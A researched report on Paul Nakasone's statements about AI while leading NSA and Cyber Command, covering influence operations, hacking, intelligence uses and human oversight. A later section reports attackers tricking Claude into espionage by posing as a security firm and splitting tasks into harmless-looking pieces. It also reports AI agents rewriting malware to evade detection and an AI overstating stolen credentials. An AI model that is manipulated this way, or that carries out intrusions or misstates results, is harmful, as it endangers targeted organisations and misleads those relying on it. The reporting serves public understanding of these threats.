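# Paul Nakasone on artificial intelligence as director of the National Security Agency, 2022 to 2024

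## Nakasone's two offices and the record of what he said about AI

Paul Nakasone is a retired US Army general who from May 2018 to February 2024 led both the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence, and US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in cyberspace. He was in office when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code) became available to anyone with a browser, including foreign intelligence services. He made few public remarks about AI. Most were only a few sentences long, and he made many of them at events on other subjects, such as Ukraine, Chinese hacking or the recruitment of programmers.

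### Two organisations under one officer

Signals intelligence is intelligence from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. NSA gathers it from foreign targets, which can involve breaking codes, and passes it to policymakers and military commanders. The agency also defends national security systems, the government networks that carry classified information or are critical to military or intelligence work, and makes codes to protect them.

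Cyber Command defends the Defense Department's own networks and carries out operations against foreign opponents. The department set it up in 2010 and made it a full combatant command in 2018, on a level with the commands that run US forces in Europe or the Pacific. Its core force in Nakasone's time had 133 teams and about 6,200 people, according to *Around the horn with the head of U.S. Cyber Command*, an account of his April 2022 testimony on the cybersecurity news site The Record.

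The "dual hat" is the arrangement under which one officer leads both NSA and Cyber Command. Its supporters argue that it speeds up decisions, because Cyber Command needs NSA's knowledge of a foreign hacking group before it can act against that group, and a single leader can decide quickly between watching and acting. The usual objection is that the two jobs conflict, because NSA can lose the access it was using to listen to a foreign network when Cyber Command disrupts it. A panel under Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the arrangement and recommended keeping it, as Senator Jack Reed noted in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations* (2023). Nakasone agreed, though he was not a neutral party, since he held both posts. He wrote that spring that two organisations under two leaders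 would be "more costly and less decisive". The dual hat remained in place after he left, and SOF News's *SOF and Cyber Leaders Testify Before Senate* (2026) lists General Joshua Rudd as the head of both organisations in April 2026.

### Persistent engagement and hunt forward

Nakasone called his approach "persistent engagement", meaning that his people should stay in constant contact with foreign hackers on networks abroad rather than wait for an attack before responding. He described how this worked to the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2023, when Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire asked about disinformation. He said NSA and Cyber Command find the group behind it overseas, examine its tradecraft, meaning its tools and habits, and share what they learn. Inside the United States, they give technical signatures to the FBI, which passes them to social media companies. They also share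 the findings with allies, and the State Department and the Treasury can add pressure of their own. He added that the work does not end because the opponents never go away.

"Hunt forward" missions were the best-known product of this approach. In testimony on 30 March 2023, printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Cyberspace Operations* (2024), Nakasone said they began in 2018 with a young captain's suggestion. When a foreign government asks for help, Cyber Command sends a team of eight to ten people to search its networks with that government's staff. The team then shares any malicious software it finds with the host country and with industry, so that companies everywhere can block it.

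Nakasone told the House that Cyber Command had by then run 47 missions in 22 countries on 70 networks. Three weeks earlier, his *Posture Statement of General Paul M. Nakasone* (2023) had reported 40 deployments in 21 countries on 59 networks, with more than 90 malware samples released to the public. The written figures probably had an earlier cut-off date. Four of the 47 missions were in Ukraine, including one that reached Kyiv on 3 December 2021, before the Russian invasion, and lasted about seventy days. Nakasone, who was judging his own programme, called the Ukrainian missions extremely successful, and he also credited Ukrainian preparation, private companies and poor Russian planning.

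Companies mattered to him partly for a legal reason. In a written answer after his April 2022 testimony, printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Operations in Cyberspace and Building Cyber Capabilities Across the Department of Defense* (2023), he explained that Cyber Command operates outside the United States, while the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency work with companies at home. But foreign hackers often work through American-owned networks. His organisations could see the hackers abroad and the companies could see them at home, so they shared information. Twelve Cyber Command staff exchanged findings with commercial firms through a programme called Under Advisement. NSA built an unclassified centre outside its gates, the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which by August 2023 was working with more than 400 companies in the defense industrial base,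 the firms that supply the US military.

He applied this thinking to AI. Asked in March 2023 what blind spot might cost the United States its edge over China and Russia, he named AI, partnerships and the private sector in one sentence. That August, in an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, he brought up AI as part of "the partnership piece". He described AI developers there much as he described defence contractors in his testimony, as firms that have something the government needs and foreign spies want to steal.

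### The statements in order

| Date | Setting | How AI came up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2022 | House Armed Services subcommittee on cyber | Mike Johnson of Louisiana asked about it |
| 7 March 2023 | Written posture statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee | It did not |
| 30 March 2023 | House Armed Services subcommittee on cyber | Four members brought it up; Nakasone raised it himself with two others |
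| 27 April 2023 | House Armed Services subcommittee on intelligence | One sentence in his prepared opening |
| May 2023 | Conference at Vanderbilt University on modern conflict | Conference remarks |
| 10 August 2023 | Interview at CSIS | One answer, to a question about staff and partnerships |
| September 2023 | Billington CyberSecurity Summit, Washington | Conference remarks |
| September 2023 | National Press Club, Washington | He announced NSA's AI Security Center |
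| 31 January 2024 | House hearing on Chinese hacking, days before he left office | The subject was attacks on US infrastructure |

AI was a side issue in Nakasone's testimony to Congress in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released. He testified to the Senate and the House on the same day, and U.S. Cyber Command's *Posture statement of Gen. Paul M. Nakasone* (2022) served for both, with a separate opening paragraph for each committee. A posture statement is the written account of threats, work and plans that a military commander gives Congress each year. He began the House session with five priorities for the year, which did not include AI: readiness, operations in defence of the nation, deterrence, recruitment and training, and the command's technical systems and budget.

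Three members of the subcommittee mentioned AI that afternoon. Blake Moore of Utah did so in a question about buying new technology, and Stephanie Bice of Oklahoma in a question about keeping staff. Nakasone answered both without discussing AI. Only Johnson asked what Cyber Command was doing with it. Nakasone described an Army experiment in patching software flaws automatically, said more work was needed, and called himself a strong supporter of the national commission on AI. The Record's round-up of both hearings covered cyber authorities, social media, the growth of the force and Russia, but did not mention AI.

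Nakasone's seven-page posture statement of 7 March 2023 surprisingly contains neither "artificial intelligence" nor "machine learning". The closest passage concerns civilian data scientists whom Army Cyber Command had called up from the reserves for research projects. By that date, ChatGPT had been public for more than three months, and Congress had told the Defense Department and Cyber Command to write a five-year AI plan in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2023. Nakasone cited that act in the statement, but for its order to set up an office for buying equipment.

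The command was working with AI even though Nakasone left it out of his seven-page statement to senators. He had described the patching experiment a year earlier, and later that month he told the House that AI and machine learning were already helping to defend military networks. The omission is evidence about priorities, because the statement covered what he thought mattered: China, Russia, elections, readiness, budget powers and the dual hat.

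Nakasone again left AI out of his spoken opening statement to the House on 30 March, but it came up in his exchanges with six members over about an hour. Ro Khanna of California asked about scholarships, William Keating of Massachusetts about training, and Matt Gaetz of Florida about a public letter from technology leaders calling for a pause in AI development. Gaetz also pressed him on whether China was ahead. Morgan Luttrell of Texas followed up with a single question covering supercomputers, AI and quantum computing. Nakasone raised AI unprompted twice, both times briefly, when he told Nick LaLota of New York that his teams should make more use of it and when he gave Richard McCormick of Georgia the answer about blind spots.

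Most of what Nakasone told Congress about AI that month was in answer to lawmakers' questions. He spoke a good deal about talent because Khanna and Keating asked about it. He said almost nothing about large language models, the systems trained on very large amounts of text behind products such as ChatGPT. He had begun to say that Cyber Command was "very, very interested" in them when Gaetz cut him off to ask again who was ahead.

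Four weeks later he appeared before a different subcommittee as director of NSA, and this time his prepared text mentioned AI. Nakasone's *Opening Statement of General Paul M. Nakasone* (2023) has one sentence on the subject, which says that rapid technological change called for better approaches to data, machine learning and AI. The next sentence is about cybersecurity partnerships. It is followed by a full paragraph on Section 702, the surveillance law under which NSA collects the communications of foreigners abroad from US providers. Congress had to renew that law by the end of the year, and the renewal was clearly what he had come to discuss.

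From May onwards he made most of his AI remarks outside Congress, and they grew more specific. CSIS's *A Front Row View of the NSA* (2023), the transcript of the August interview, contains only one answer on AI, but it covers more ground than anything he had said in the spring. He discussed what generative models offered both sides of NSA's work, the need for a human in the loop (a person, not the AI system, making the decision), a roadmap in preparation, and AI companies as targets for theft. His interviewer, the former NSA general counsel Glenn Gerstell, had raised AI earlier in a question about China and advanced technology, but Nakasone talked about the big hacking incidents of 2021 and the need for new encryption. Seven weeks after the interview he announced the AI Security Center, a body within NSA to protect AI systems from foreign attack and theft.

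### The 2024 posture statement

Timothy Haugh succeeded Nakasone in February 2024, so the posture statement of 10 April 2024 is Haugh's, although it mostly covers Nakasone's last year. Haugh (2024), in *Posture Statement of General Timothy D Haugh*, projected that China and Russia would use AI to develop autonomous cyber weapons. He linked China's investment in AI to its cloud computing, 5G networks and large industrial base. He also argued that in future the advantage would go to the side better at collecting data, building models from it and updating them quickly, while denying the same to its opponents.

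According to Haugh's statement, in September 2023, while Nakasone was still in command, the Defense Department and Cyber Command finished the five-year plan that Congress had ordered. The plan aimed to supply AI for every kind of cyber mission, to counter AI threats while exploiting new openings, and to make AI easier to adopt. More than a dozen partner organisations were helping carry it out. Haugh added that Cyber Command had used forms of AI "for years now", which makes the absence of AI from the previous year's statement look even more like a choice of emphasis. The forecast about autonomous weapons is Haugh's. Nakasone may have shared it, but he did not make it in the 2023 statement or in his open testimony that March.

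In June 2024, four months after leaving office, Nakasone joined the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, so he had a duty to an AI developer when making any later statements about AI.

### What he kept for closed sessions, and for whom he spoke

Both House cyber hearings went straight from an open session into a classified one, and Nakasone used the classified session to avoid saying much in the open one. When Johnson asked in 2022 which uses of AI looked most promising for Cyber Command, he said there were many and deferred the details to "a different venue". When Luttrell asked in 2023 what the experts were telling him about the American position, he spoke in general terms about combining intelligence with military operations and twice offered to continue in private. His short public answers are therefore weak evidence either that he had little to say or that impressive work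 was under way in secret. He was also a serving officer and treated some questions as matters for politicians. He told Gaetz that a pause in AI development was a piece of policy and that he had not thought about it.

The dual hat also makes Nakasone's statements harder to attribute, since "we" could mean NSA, Cyber Command or both. He sometimes distinguished between them. Asked in 2022 about protecting border technology, he told the House Armed Services Committee that NSA had a role but Cyber Command did not. He was less careful when discussing AI. At CSIS he introduced the subject as one for "the agency and U.S. Cyber Command", described what "our agency" had done with machine learning, and then said that "we" were working on an AI roadmap. This may be the plan that Haugh described, which was finished the next month, or it may be a separate document, since Haugh's plan was for military cyber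 operations and Nakasone described his roadmap as a way of dealing with private companies.

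## How he expected foreign states and criminals to use AI

While in office, Nakasone talked less about AI in hacking than about AI in influence operations, which are a state's covert or deceptive efforts to shape opinion or behaviour in another country. Judging by the evidence since then, AI has helped hackers a great deal, while AI-written propaganda has mostly reached few readers.

### Influence operations and elections

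On 5 May 2023, after a speech at Vanderbilt University, Nakasone told reporters that he was "watching very carefully" for Russian use of generative AI in influence operations. He called Russia the best in the world at such operations, according to The Record's *Nakasone on the military's cyber strategy, surveillance powers and 'hunt forward' missions* (2023). He wondered aloud whether the Russians would change their methods and move towards "greater online videos or recordings that are different", but did not claim that they had started.

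Generative AI can make almost every stage of such an operation cheaper. Suppose a foreign agency wants to turn voters against military aid in a country whose language few of its staff speak. It used to need writers fluent enough to pass as locals, and their mistakes could give them away. A language model writes fluently in dozens of languages, so one employee with a list of talking points can do the work of a team of writers. Because each extra article costs almost nothing, the employee can also rewrite a story fifty ways for different regions or political camps, which makes the copies harder to detect by searching for repeated text.

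The foreign agency can then use AI to invent people to publish the posts. An image generator can produce a face that appears nowhere else online, so investigators cannot trace it to a stolen photograph, and a language model can write the person's biography and answer replies in character. Finally, the agency can use cloned voices and generated video to fake a candidate's private remark without an impersonator or real footage.

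Even if AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce, propagandists still need control over what people see. Nakasone had described such control five weeks earlier, when Khanna asked him about TikTok. He told the House Armed Services Committee that a third of American adults got their news from the app and that 150 million people used it every day, which gave a foreign nation "a platform for information operations". He did not mention AI in that answer.

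He discussed elections again at the National Press Club on 28 September 2023. Asked whether the United States had detected Russian or Chinese attempts to influence the 2024 presidential election, he replied, "We haven't seen that yet" (Associated Press, *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia*, 2023). He added that many other countries would vote first and that the United States would help its allies deter interference. The question was about interference of any kind, so his answer is weak evidence of his views on AI.

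He was vaguer about deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, video or sound of real people. He said people needed to be vigilant and that his team was working to "understand the threat techniques of our adversaries", according to Defense One's *NSA to stand up AI security center*. The new centre would help with that. In the published accounts of the event, he gives no example of a foreign deepfake and no estimate of how many votes one might change.

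### Hacking and crime

Nakasone's forecast about hacking was a single sentence from March 2023. When Gaetz asked whether America's opponents would join a pause in AI development, Nakasone replied that AI was something "our adversaries are going to continue to look to exploit", without naming a country or technique. In September he said that adversaries were "moving quickly to develop and apply their own AI", but he said this to introduce a warning about attacks on American AI systems. He hardly mentioned criminals in his remarks on AI.

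A language model can help an attacker before, during and after a break-in. Many break-ins start with phishing, a message that tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. The attacker has to find out who works at the target and what messages they would expect, and a model can gather that from public sources in minutes. It can then write the message in the right language and tone. It can also write or repair code and explain unfamiliar software to someone who has just broken into it. Afterwards it can sort the stolen data, which helps a spy who has a million emails and few people to read them.

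Rob Joyce, NSA's director of cybersecurity under Nakasone, gave a much fuller public account. In April 2023 he said he did not expect "super-AI hacking" in the near term but thought hackers who used AI would outperform those who did not, according to Federal Times' *AI tools like ChatGPT likely to empower hacks, NSA cyber boss warns* (2023).

At a conference in New York on 9 January 2024, Joyce, Nakasone's cybersecurity director, said attackers were already using AI to write better English to their victims, in phishing emails and in more elaborate approaches. He also said that "less capable people" were starting to use it to guide the technical side of a hack, according to Fordham University's *Hackers Use AI to Improve English, Says NSA Official*. The users included criminals and hackers working for foreign intelligence agencies, according to Science of Security Virtual Organization's *NSA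 Official Warns of Hackers Using AI to Perfect Their English*. Joyce nevertheless thought AI favoured the defence in the near term. Nakasone presumably knew what Joyce knew, but the public account is Joyce's.

### Nakasone's reassessments, 2024 and 2025

Nakasone became less worried about elections after he retired. In January 2024, while still in office, he told a House panel that he expected the November vote to be the most secure yet. Soon after leaving office, he told reporters that he had not seen AI used in any foreign election to a degree that made him think "Oh, my goodness, that's concerning". He expected the technology to improve, however, and said the continuing problem was detecting false material and exposing it quickly, according to Defense One's *'I feel really good' about election security, former NSA chief says*.

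He went further in October 2024, two weeks before the presidential election. The Washington Times (2024) reported that he had been worried about Chinese election meddling and deepfakes when he left NSA, but quoted him as saying that both "really are nonissues to me". He thought interfering in the presidential race was too risky for Beijing, which had targeted particular contests in 2022. The newspaper also paraphrased him as saying that adversaries' use of ChatGPT was not having an impact. He was on OpenAI's board by then, so he may have known more than most people about how foreign states were using the product, but he also had a reason to play down the harm. The same week, US intelligence agencies said they expected Chinese influence operations after the vote.

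In February 2025 Nakasone told a security conference in Washington that the United States was falling "increasingly behind" its opponents in cyberspace. He asked how far off it was for an AI agent, a system that carries out a long task by itself, to be used as a weapon. It would move through a network, adapt to the layout, evade the defences and choose targets, according to CyberScoop's *Former NSA, Cyber Command chief Paul Nakasone says U.S. falling behind*.

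A month later he was less sure which side AI would help. He told The Record, in *Gen. Paul Nakasone says China is now our biggest cyber threat*, that when he left NSA he had been "convinced that this was going to be an offensive tool" with a large effect. That is a much stronger expectation than he expressed in his short public answers on hacking in 2023. The 2024 elections changed his mind, because he thought AI had helped the defenders more, and he now said "the jury's out". Elections are an odd basis for that conclusion, since detecting fake videos is a different job from keeping hackers out of a power company. He acknowledged that AI agents might overcome some of the difficulties of attacking.

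Nakasone's one specific claim about China in the same interview was that the Salt Typhoon hackers had used large language models to identify and target particular people from the data they had collected. Salt Typhoon is Western researchers' name for a Chinese operation that broke into American telephone companies. He did not explain how he knew. When the interviewer asked what he had seen of adversaries using AI, he cited the Wall Street Journal and other media.

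### AI in hacking since 2025

In mid-September 2025, seven months after the February speech, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, detected something close to the agent he had described. A Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into networks. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

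The hackers got Claude to take part by posing as employees of a legitimate security firm testing its clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Claude then mapped the networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the data it took by intelligence value. In one example, it worked on a break-in for one to four hours and needed two to ten minutes of a person's attention. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. Claude's mistakes slowed the hackers down, because it reported having passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery.

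Joyce's forecast of no "super-AI hacking" in the near term held for a little over two years. Nakasone's reported remark that ChatGPT was having no impact may have been right in October 2024, but it would be a poor guide to AI models in general a year later.

The cases from 2026 are more serious. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking espionage operation, consistent with the state-linked group Midnight Blizzard, that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected again. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also broke into a government agency in North Africa and took over 300,000 people's national identity records.

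That operation had most of what Nakasone described in February 2025, including the ability to evade defences. The exception was that people still chose the targets in the hacking cases Anthropic investigated.

Criminals have caught up too. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it, took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' cloud systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) reports that two Chinese undergraduates used Claude to look for flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible "zero-days", flaws unknown to the manufacturer, in a single month. These cases go well beyond the help with hacking that Joyce had said less capable people would get. Anthropic concluded that investigators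 can no longer tell a state from an amateur by the sophistication of an attack.

Google's own investigations found the same trend. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported malicious software in live operations that used AI to change its behaviour as it ran. The May 2026 edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), described "industrial-scale" use of AI. That month, according to Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*, Google also identified for the first time an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The attacker was a criminal who planned to use the exploit widely to get around two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. Google may have stopped the campaign before it began.

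These reports are good evidence of what attackers can do with AI, but they cannot show how often they do it. Each company sees mainly its own products and customers, and Anthropic chose its 2026 cases because they were unusual. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) gives a broader count. Of the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, 67.3 percent had used AI to make malware or other attack tools. That figure covers only people Anthropic caught, and it does not show how many of them would have managed without AI.

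### Persuasion in experiments and in real campaigns

AI is good at changing minds in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 typed conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

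The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI systems outperformed professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and canvassers by about 7.

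AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. The AI systems replied almost instantly, averaging 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since had extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell true claims from false. A propagandist therefore loses little by making things up.

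Most of the effect wore off, though. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who responded, the AI effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an earlier experiment with 5,267 people, which found no evidence that a chatbot was more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The two results do not contradict each other, because the earlier experiment used an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a different human comparison. Together they suggest that the size of AI's advantage depends heavily on the model and on what it is compared with.

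These experiments don't test whether a foreign campaign could reach people and keep their attention. Hackenburg's participants were paid to take part, and their policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A propagandist has to find people, get past the platforms' checks and hold the attention of readers who can leave at any moment. Even an effect of several points per conversation would make little difference overall if few people had the conversation.

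The influence operations that Anthropic found in 2026 mostly failed to gain an audience. In one commercial operation, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, under the names of invented journalists, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on them. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real people. In another, a Turkish company built a platform with about a thousand fake accounts to influence Malaysian politics, and Anthropic found no sign that its material had spread into genuine communities.

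Russian operators did better when they already had a broadcaster. One used Claude to prepare daily material for a radio station in the Central African Republic, which aired it as local journalism. Others wrote for the Russian state outlets Sputnik and RT. Even with such outlets, the measured audience could be small. One Telegram post that Anthropic matched to Claude's output had about 2,000 views. Anthropic measured how far the material spread but not whether it changed anyone's mind. Its cases are also mostly text, so they do not answer Nakasone's May 2023 question about new kinds of video and recordings.

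## How he wanted NSA and Cyber Command to use AI

AI can help NSA sort intercepted emails, just as it can help a foreign spy sort stolen ones. Nakasone told the Billington summit in September 2023 that his agency used AI "primarily with our signals intelligence mission", according to NSA's *GEN Nakasone Offers Insight into Future of Cybersecurity and SIGINT* (2023). That year he also mentioned using AI for cybersecurity and business functions at NSA and for the defence of military networks, and using large language models at Cyber Command. He did not explain any of these uses in detail.

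### Sorting intercepted communications

Nakasone's fullest public exchange on AI in intelligence, on 27 April 2023, is recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *A Review of the Defense Intelligence Enterprise's Posture and Capabilities* (2024). Jeff Jackson of North Carolina asked whether AI would become critical to both collecting data and turning it into intelligence. Nakasone said he believed it would, and spoke of the power of "bringing together so much information" and going through it quickly.

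He did not say how NSA does this. In general, such a system uses speech recognition to turn recorded calls into text, and translation software to put the calls and written messages into English. A model then scores each item for its relevance to a question, such as where a missile unit is going. The analyst receives a list ranked by score, perhaps with summaries, and can open the originals. Alongside this, speaker identification turns a voice into a set of measurements and compares them with those of known people, which helps to find a target who has changed phones.

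The American Civil Liberties Union notes in its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024) that NSA officials have mentioned "speaker identification" and "human language processing" among the agency's uses of AI. So the general picture is probably accurate, though the details are secret.

Mistakes can happen at every step. The software may transcribe a name incorrectly, the translation may not convey a joke, and a language model may add something to its summary that nobody said. An analyst who opens the original can catch these errors, but will probably never open an important call that the model scored too low.

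After agreeing with Jackson, Nakasone added, without being asked, that AI was "by no means a panacea" because some of its output was incorrect. He said NSA had to be "very, very judicious" about understanding what the models could and could not do. Jackson then asked whether AI was the biggest game changer in Nakasone's field since he had joined it. Nakasone replied that it was the biggest he could think of "as we go forward", and that it would also transform the economy and daily life.

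Jackson supplied the phrase "game changer", and Nakasone's answer was mainly a forecast, but the warning was Nakasone's own. The forecast and the warning are compatible, since a tool can change how an agency works and still need constant checking. He gave no error rate for any NSA system, so his answers don't show how much checking its analysts had to do. Ronald Moultrie, the Pentagon's intelligence chief, agreed with him at the same hearing and added that a model's output would only be as good as the data it learned from.

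### Cybersecurity, office work and military networks

Nakasone sounded less certain about how to use AI for cybersecurity. Defense One's *NSA 'recently completed' AI strategic study, director says* quotes him as saying "I would look at it differently for our cybersecurity mission", and reports that he included business functions. In NSA's account of the same talk, he asks, "How do we look at it differently for our cybersecurity mission?" If NSA's wording is right, he was describing a problem the agency was still working on.

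Neither account explains the difference, but one plausible reason is that mistakes do more harm in some uses than in others. If AI wrongly marks an intercepted call as important, an analyst loses a few minutes, but if it wrongly disconnects a computer on a military network, it may stop people doing their jobs. As for business functions, a general example, not one Nakasone gave, is that a model could summarize a long contract for an employee to check.

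He was more definite about the Defense Department's own networks. On 30 March 2023 he told William Keating that AI and machine learning were already helping to defend them "in some part today", according to the House Armed Services Committee. Again, he did not describe the system. Such software typically learns the usual pattern from records of who logged in, which programs ran and which computers exchanged data. It then flags departures from that pattern, such as an accountant's laptop copying engineering files. An analyst gets an alert with the records behind it and has to work out whether the activity is spying or legitimate work.

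Cyber Command's use of large language models is the least clear, because Matt Gaetz interrupted Nakasone before he could say what the command wanted them for. An operator might give a model captured malware and get an explanation in plain English, which a specialist would then test. Four weeks later Nakasone told Jackson that NSA had been interested in large language models for "many, many years". Models like the one behind ChatGPT were about five years old at the time, so he was probably including older kinds of language software.

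### The NSA roadmap and the Cyber Command plan

Nakasone's two organisations wrote separate plans for AI. NSA's began with a 60-day study, which looked at what the agency already did with AI. The first question was how generative AI and machine learning "fit into the future", as he put it in MeriTalk's report of the Billington talk. The resulting roadmap also considered how AI might affect the agency's staff, according to Defense One. This is probably the roadmap he had described as unfinished at CSIS in August, because by 5 September he was calling it "recently completed".

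Congress ordered a five-year AI plan for Cyber Command in the *FY2023 NDAA, Section 1554* (2022), which became law on 23 December 2022. It made the head of the command and the Defense Department's chief information officer jointly responsible for the plan. They had to consult several other officials, including the director of NSA, according to DefenseScoop's *Cybercom establishes AI task force*. Nakasone led both Cyber Command and NSA, so he was responsible for the plan and was also one of the officials to be consulted on it.

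The plan had to list the AI systems, prototypes and data already in use. The same section of the law also called for a comparison of American and adversary work on AI in cyberspace, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This would have given Congress a baseline for judging progress.

The public has seen only outlines of the plan. Cyber Command's Michael Clark presented it in September 2024, seven months after Nakasone left, at an event hosted by the software company C3 AI. The plan contained more than 100 activities, and a new task force in the Cyber National Mission Force would carry it out, according to U.S. Cyber Command (2024). MeriTalk reported that the work would start with more than 60 pilot projects. The command was trying AI widely, but these figures don't measure whether any of the projects worked.

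NSA's roadmap is even more obscure. The ACLU's March 2024 request for the agency's AI documents listed two "roadmaps", a "strategic study", a "five-year plan" and a "60-day study" that Nakasone or his deputy had mentioned, as well as the plan required by law. Several of these may be different names for the same document.

### Recruiting people who understand AI

Nakasone thought the shortage of skilled people was at least as important as the technology. When Gaetz asked about a pause in AI development, he said he was focused on building "a bigger pool of people" who could work on it. He told Ro Khanna that the government should pay for students to study AI in return for public service, as existing scholarships already did for cybersecurity. Cyber Command had also set up a network of more than 100 universities to encourage students to consider government work.

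Pay was the main difficulty in hiring. By March 2023, 97 percent of Cyber Command's civilians were in a personnel system that allowed higher pay for cyber skills. A 2021 law let the command pay even more to a few highly technical specialists, and Nakasone said he was aiming to hire four. Four people can matter a lot in a research team, but they were too few to spread AI skills through a force of thousands. He also wanted engineers to join in mid-career for a few years, which is unusual in the military.

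Nakasone told CSIS that NSA would hire more than 3,000 people in 2023 and replace perhaps half its civilian workforce within five years, as employees who had joined in the late 1980s retired. He did not say how many of the recruits would work on AI. He wanted former employees to be able to return and was considering letting staff do some work outside secure rooms. Both ideas would suit AI engineers, who can easily find work elsewhere.

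### "Our decisions are made by humans"

In September 2023, someone at the National Press Club asked Nakasone about automating threat analysis and alerts, and he gave his clearest rule for using AI. "AI helps us, but our decisions are made by humans," he said, according to the Associated Press. He called that an important distinction.

An invented example shows why the rule makes sense and why it is hard to follow. Suppose a network produces 10 million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and 100 of them are malicious. An AI detector catches 99 percent of the malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. Because there are so many harmless events, it raises about 10,000 false alarms along with 99 correct alerts, so only about one alert in a hundred is real.

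A system that automatically acted on every alert would cut off about 10,000 innocent users or programs a day, so someone has to judge the alerts. At five minutes each, 10,100 alerts would take about 105 analysts a full eight-hour day. Tired analysts who have just dismissed ninety false alarms may dismiss the next alert too quickly. Making the detector catch all 100 attacks would hardly help, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 percent would leave about 1,100 alerts, of which one in eleven would be real.

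A second AI filter could reduce the load. Suppose it throws out 95 percent of the false alarms but also 5 percent of the real attacks.

| Stage of the invented example | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events in a day | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |
| Flagged by the detector | 99 | about 10,000 | about 10,100 |
| Left after the second filter | about 94 | about 500 | about 594 |

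Six analysts could now do the work, and nearly one alert in six would be real. But the filter would have dismissed about five attacks without anyone looking at them. The analysts would still make every decision about the alerts they saw, but the software would determine which alerts reached them. A ranked list of intercepted calls likewise determines which calls analysts review.

Nakasone's rule is therefore easiest to defend for serious decisions, such as whether to attack a foreign server or spy on a particular person. Waiting for a person to make routine decisions, such as whether to block a known virus, would only help the attacker. The Associated Press account does not show him making that distinction. Someone would also have to enforce the rule. In April 2023, in an exchange Nakasone did not join, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan asked who at the Defense Department was responsible for the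 ethics of using AI. Moultrie said the policy office set the guidelines with help from lawyers and other agencies, and Slotkin suggested that it "might need to be someone's responsibility".

Human approval is also weak protection if people trust the software too much or have too little time to check it. If a system recommends a target based on intelligence that is years out of date, the person approving it will not catch the mistake without the time and means to find out how old the intelligence is.

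### Secrecy and the inspectors' reviews

The ACLU's main complaint was that the public could not judge any of this. It requested NSA's AI studies on 7 March 2024, a month after Nakasone left office, and sued in a New York federal court on 25 April after receiving none of them. The ACLU argued that NSA might be using AI to choose surveillance targets or to search huge collections of data that included Americans' messages. It also warned that biased training data could lead the agency to investigate the wrong people. The ACLU had no proof that NSA was doing these things and was suing to find out.

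Intelligence agencies have a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a target who knows what the software looks for can avoid it. That case supports blacking out technical passages more than withholding whole documents, particularly rules on privacy. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the inventory of AI uses that other federal agencies must compile, according to FedScoop's *ACLU seeks AI records from NSA, Defense Department in new lawsuit*. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on leaks, lawsuits and inspectors.

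The ACLU (2024) listed the lawsuit as ongoing in May 2024. One of the documents it wanted, a joint review of AI in NSA's signals intelligence work, may since have come out, at least in part. The inspectors general of NSA and the Defense Department completed the review in October 2022. The web page for the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) still marks the review as classified but offers a copy in the office's reading room for released records.

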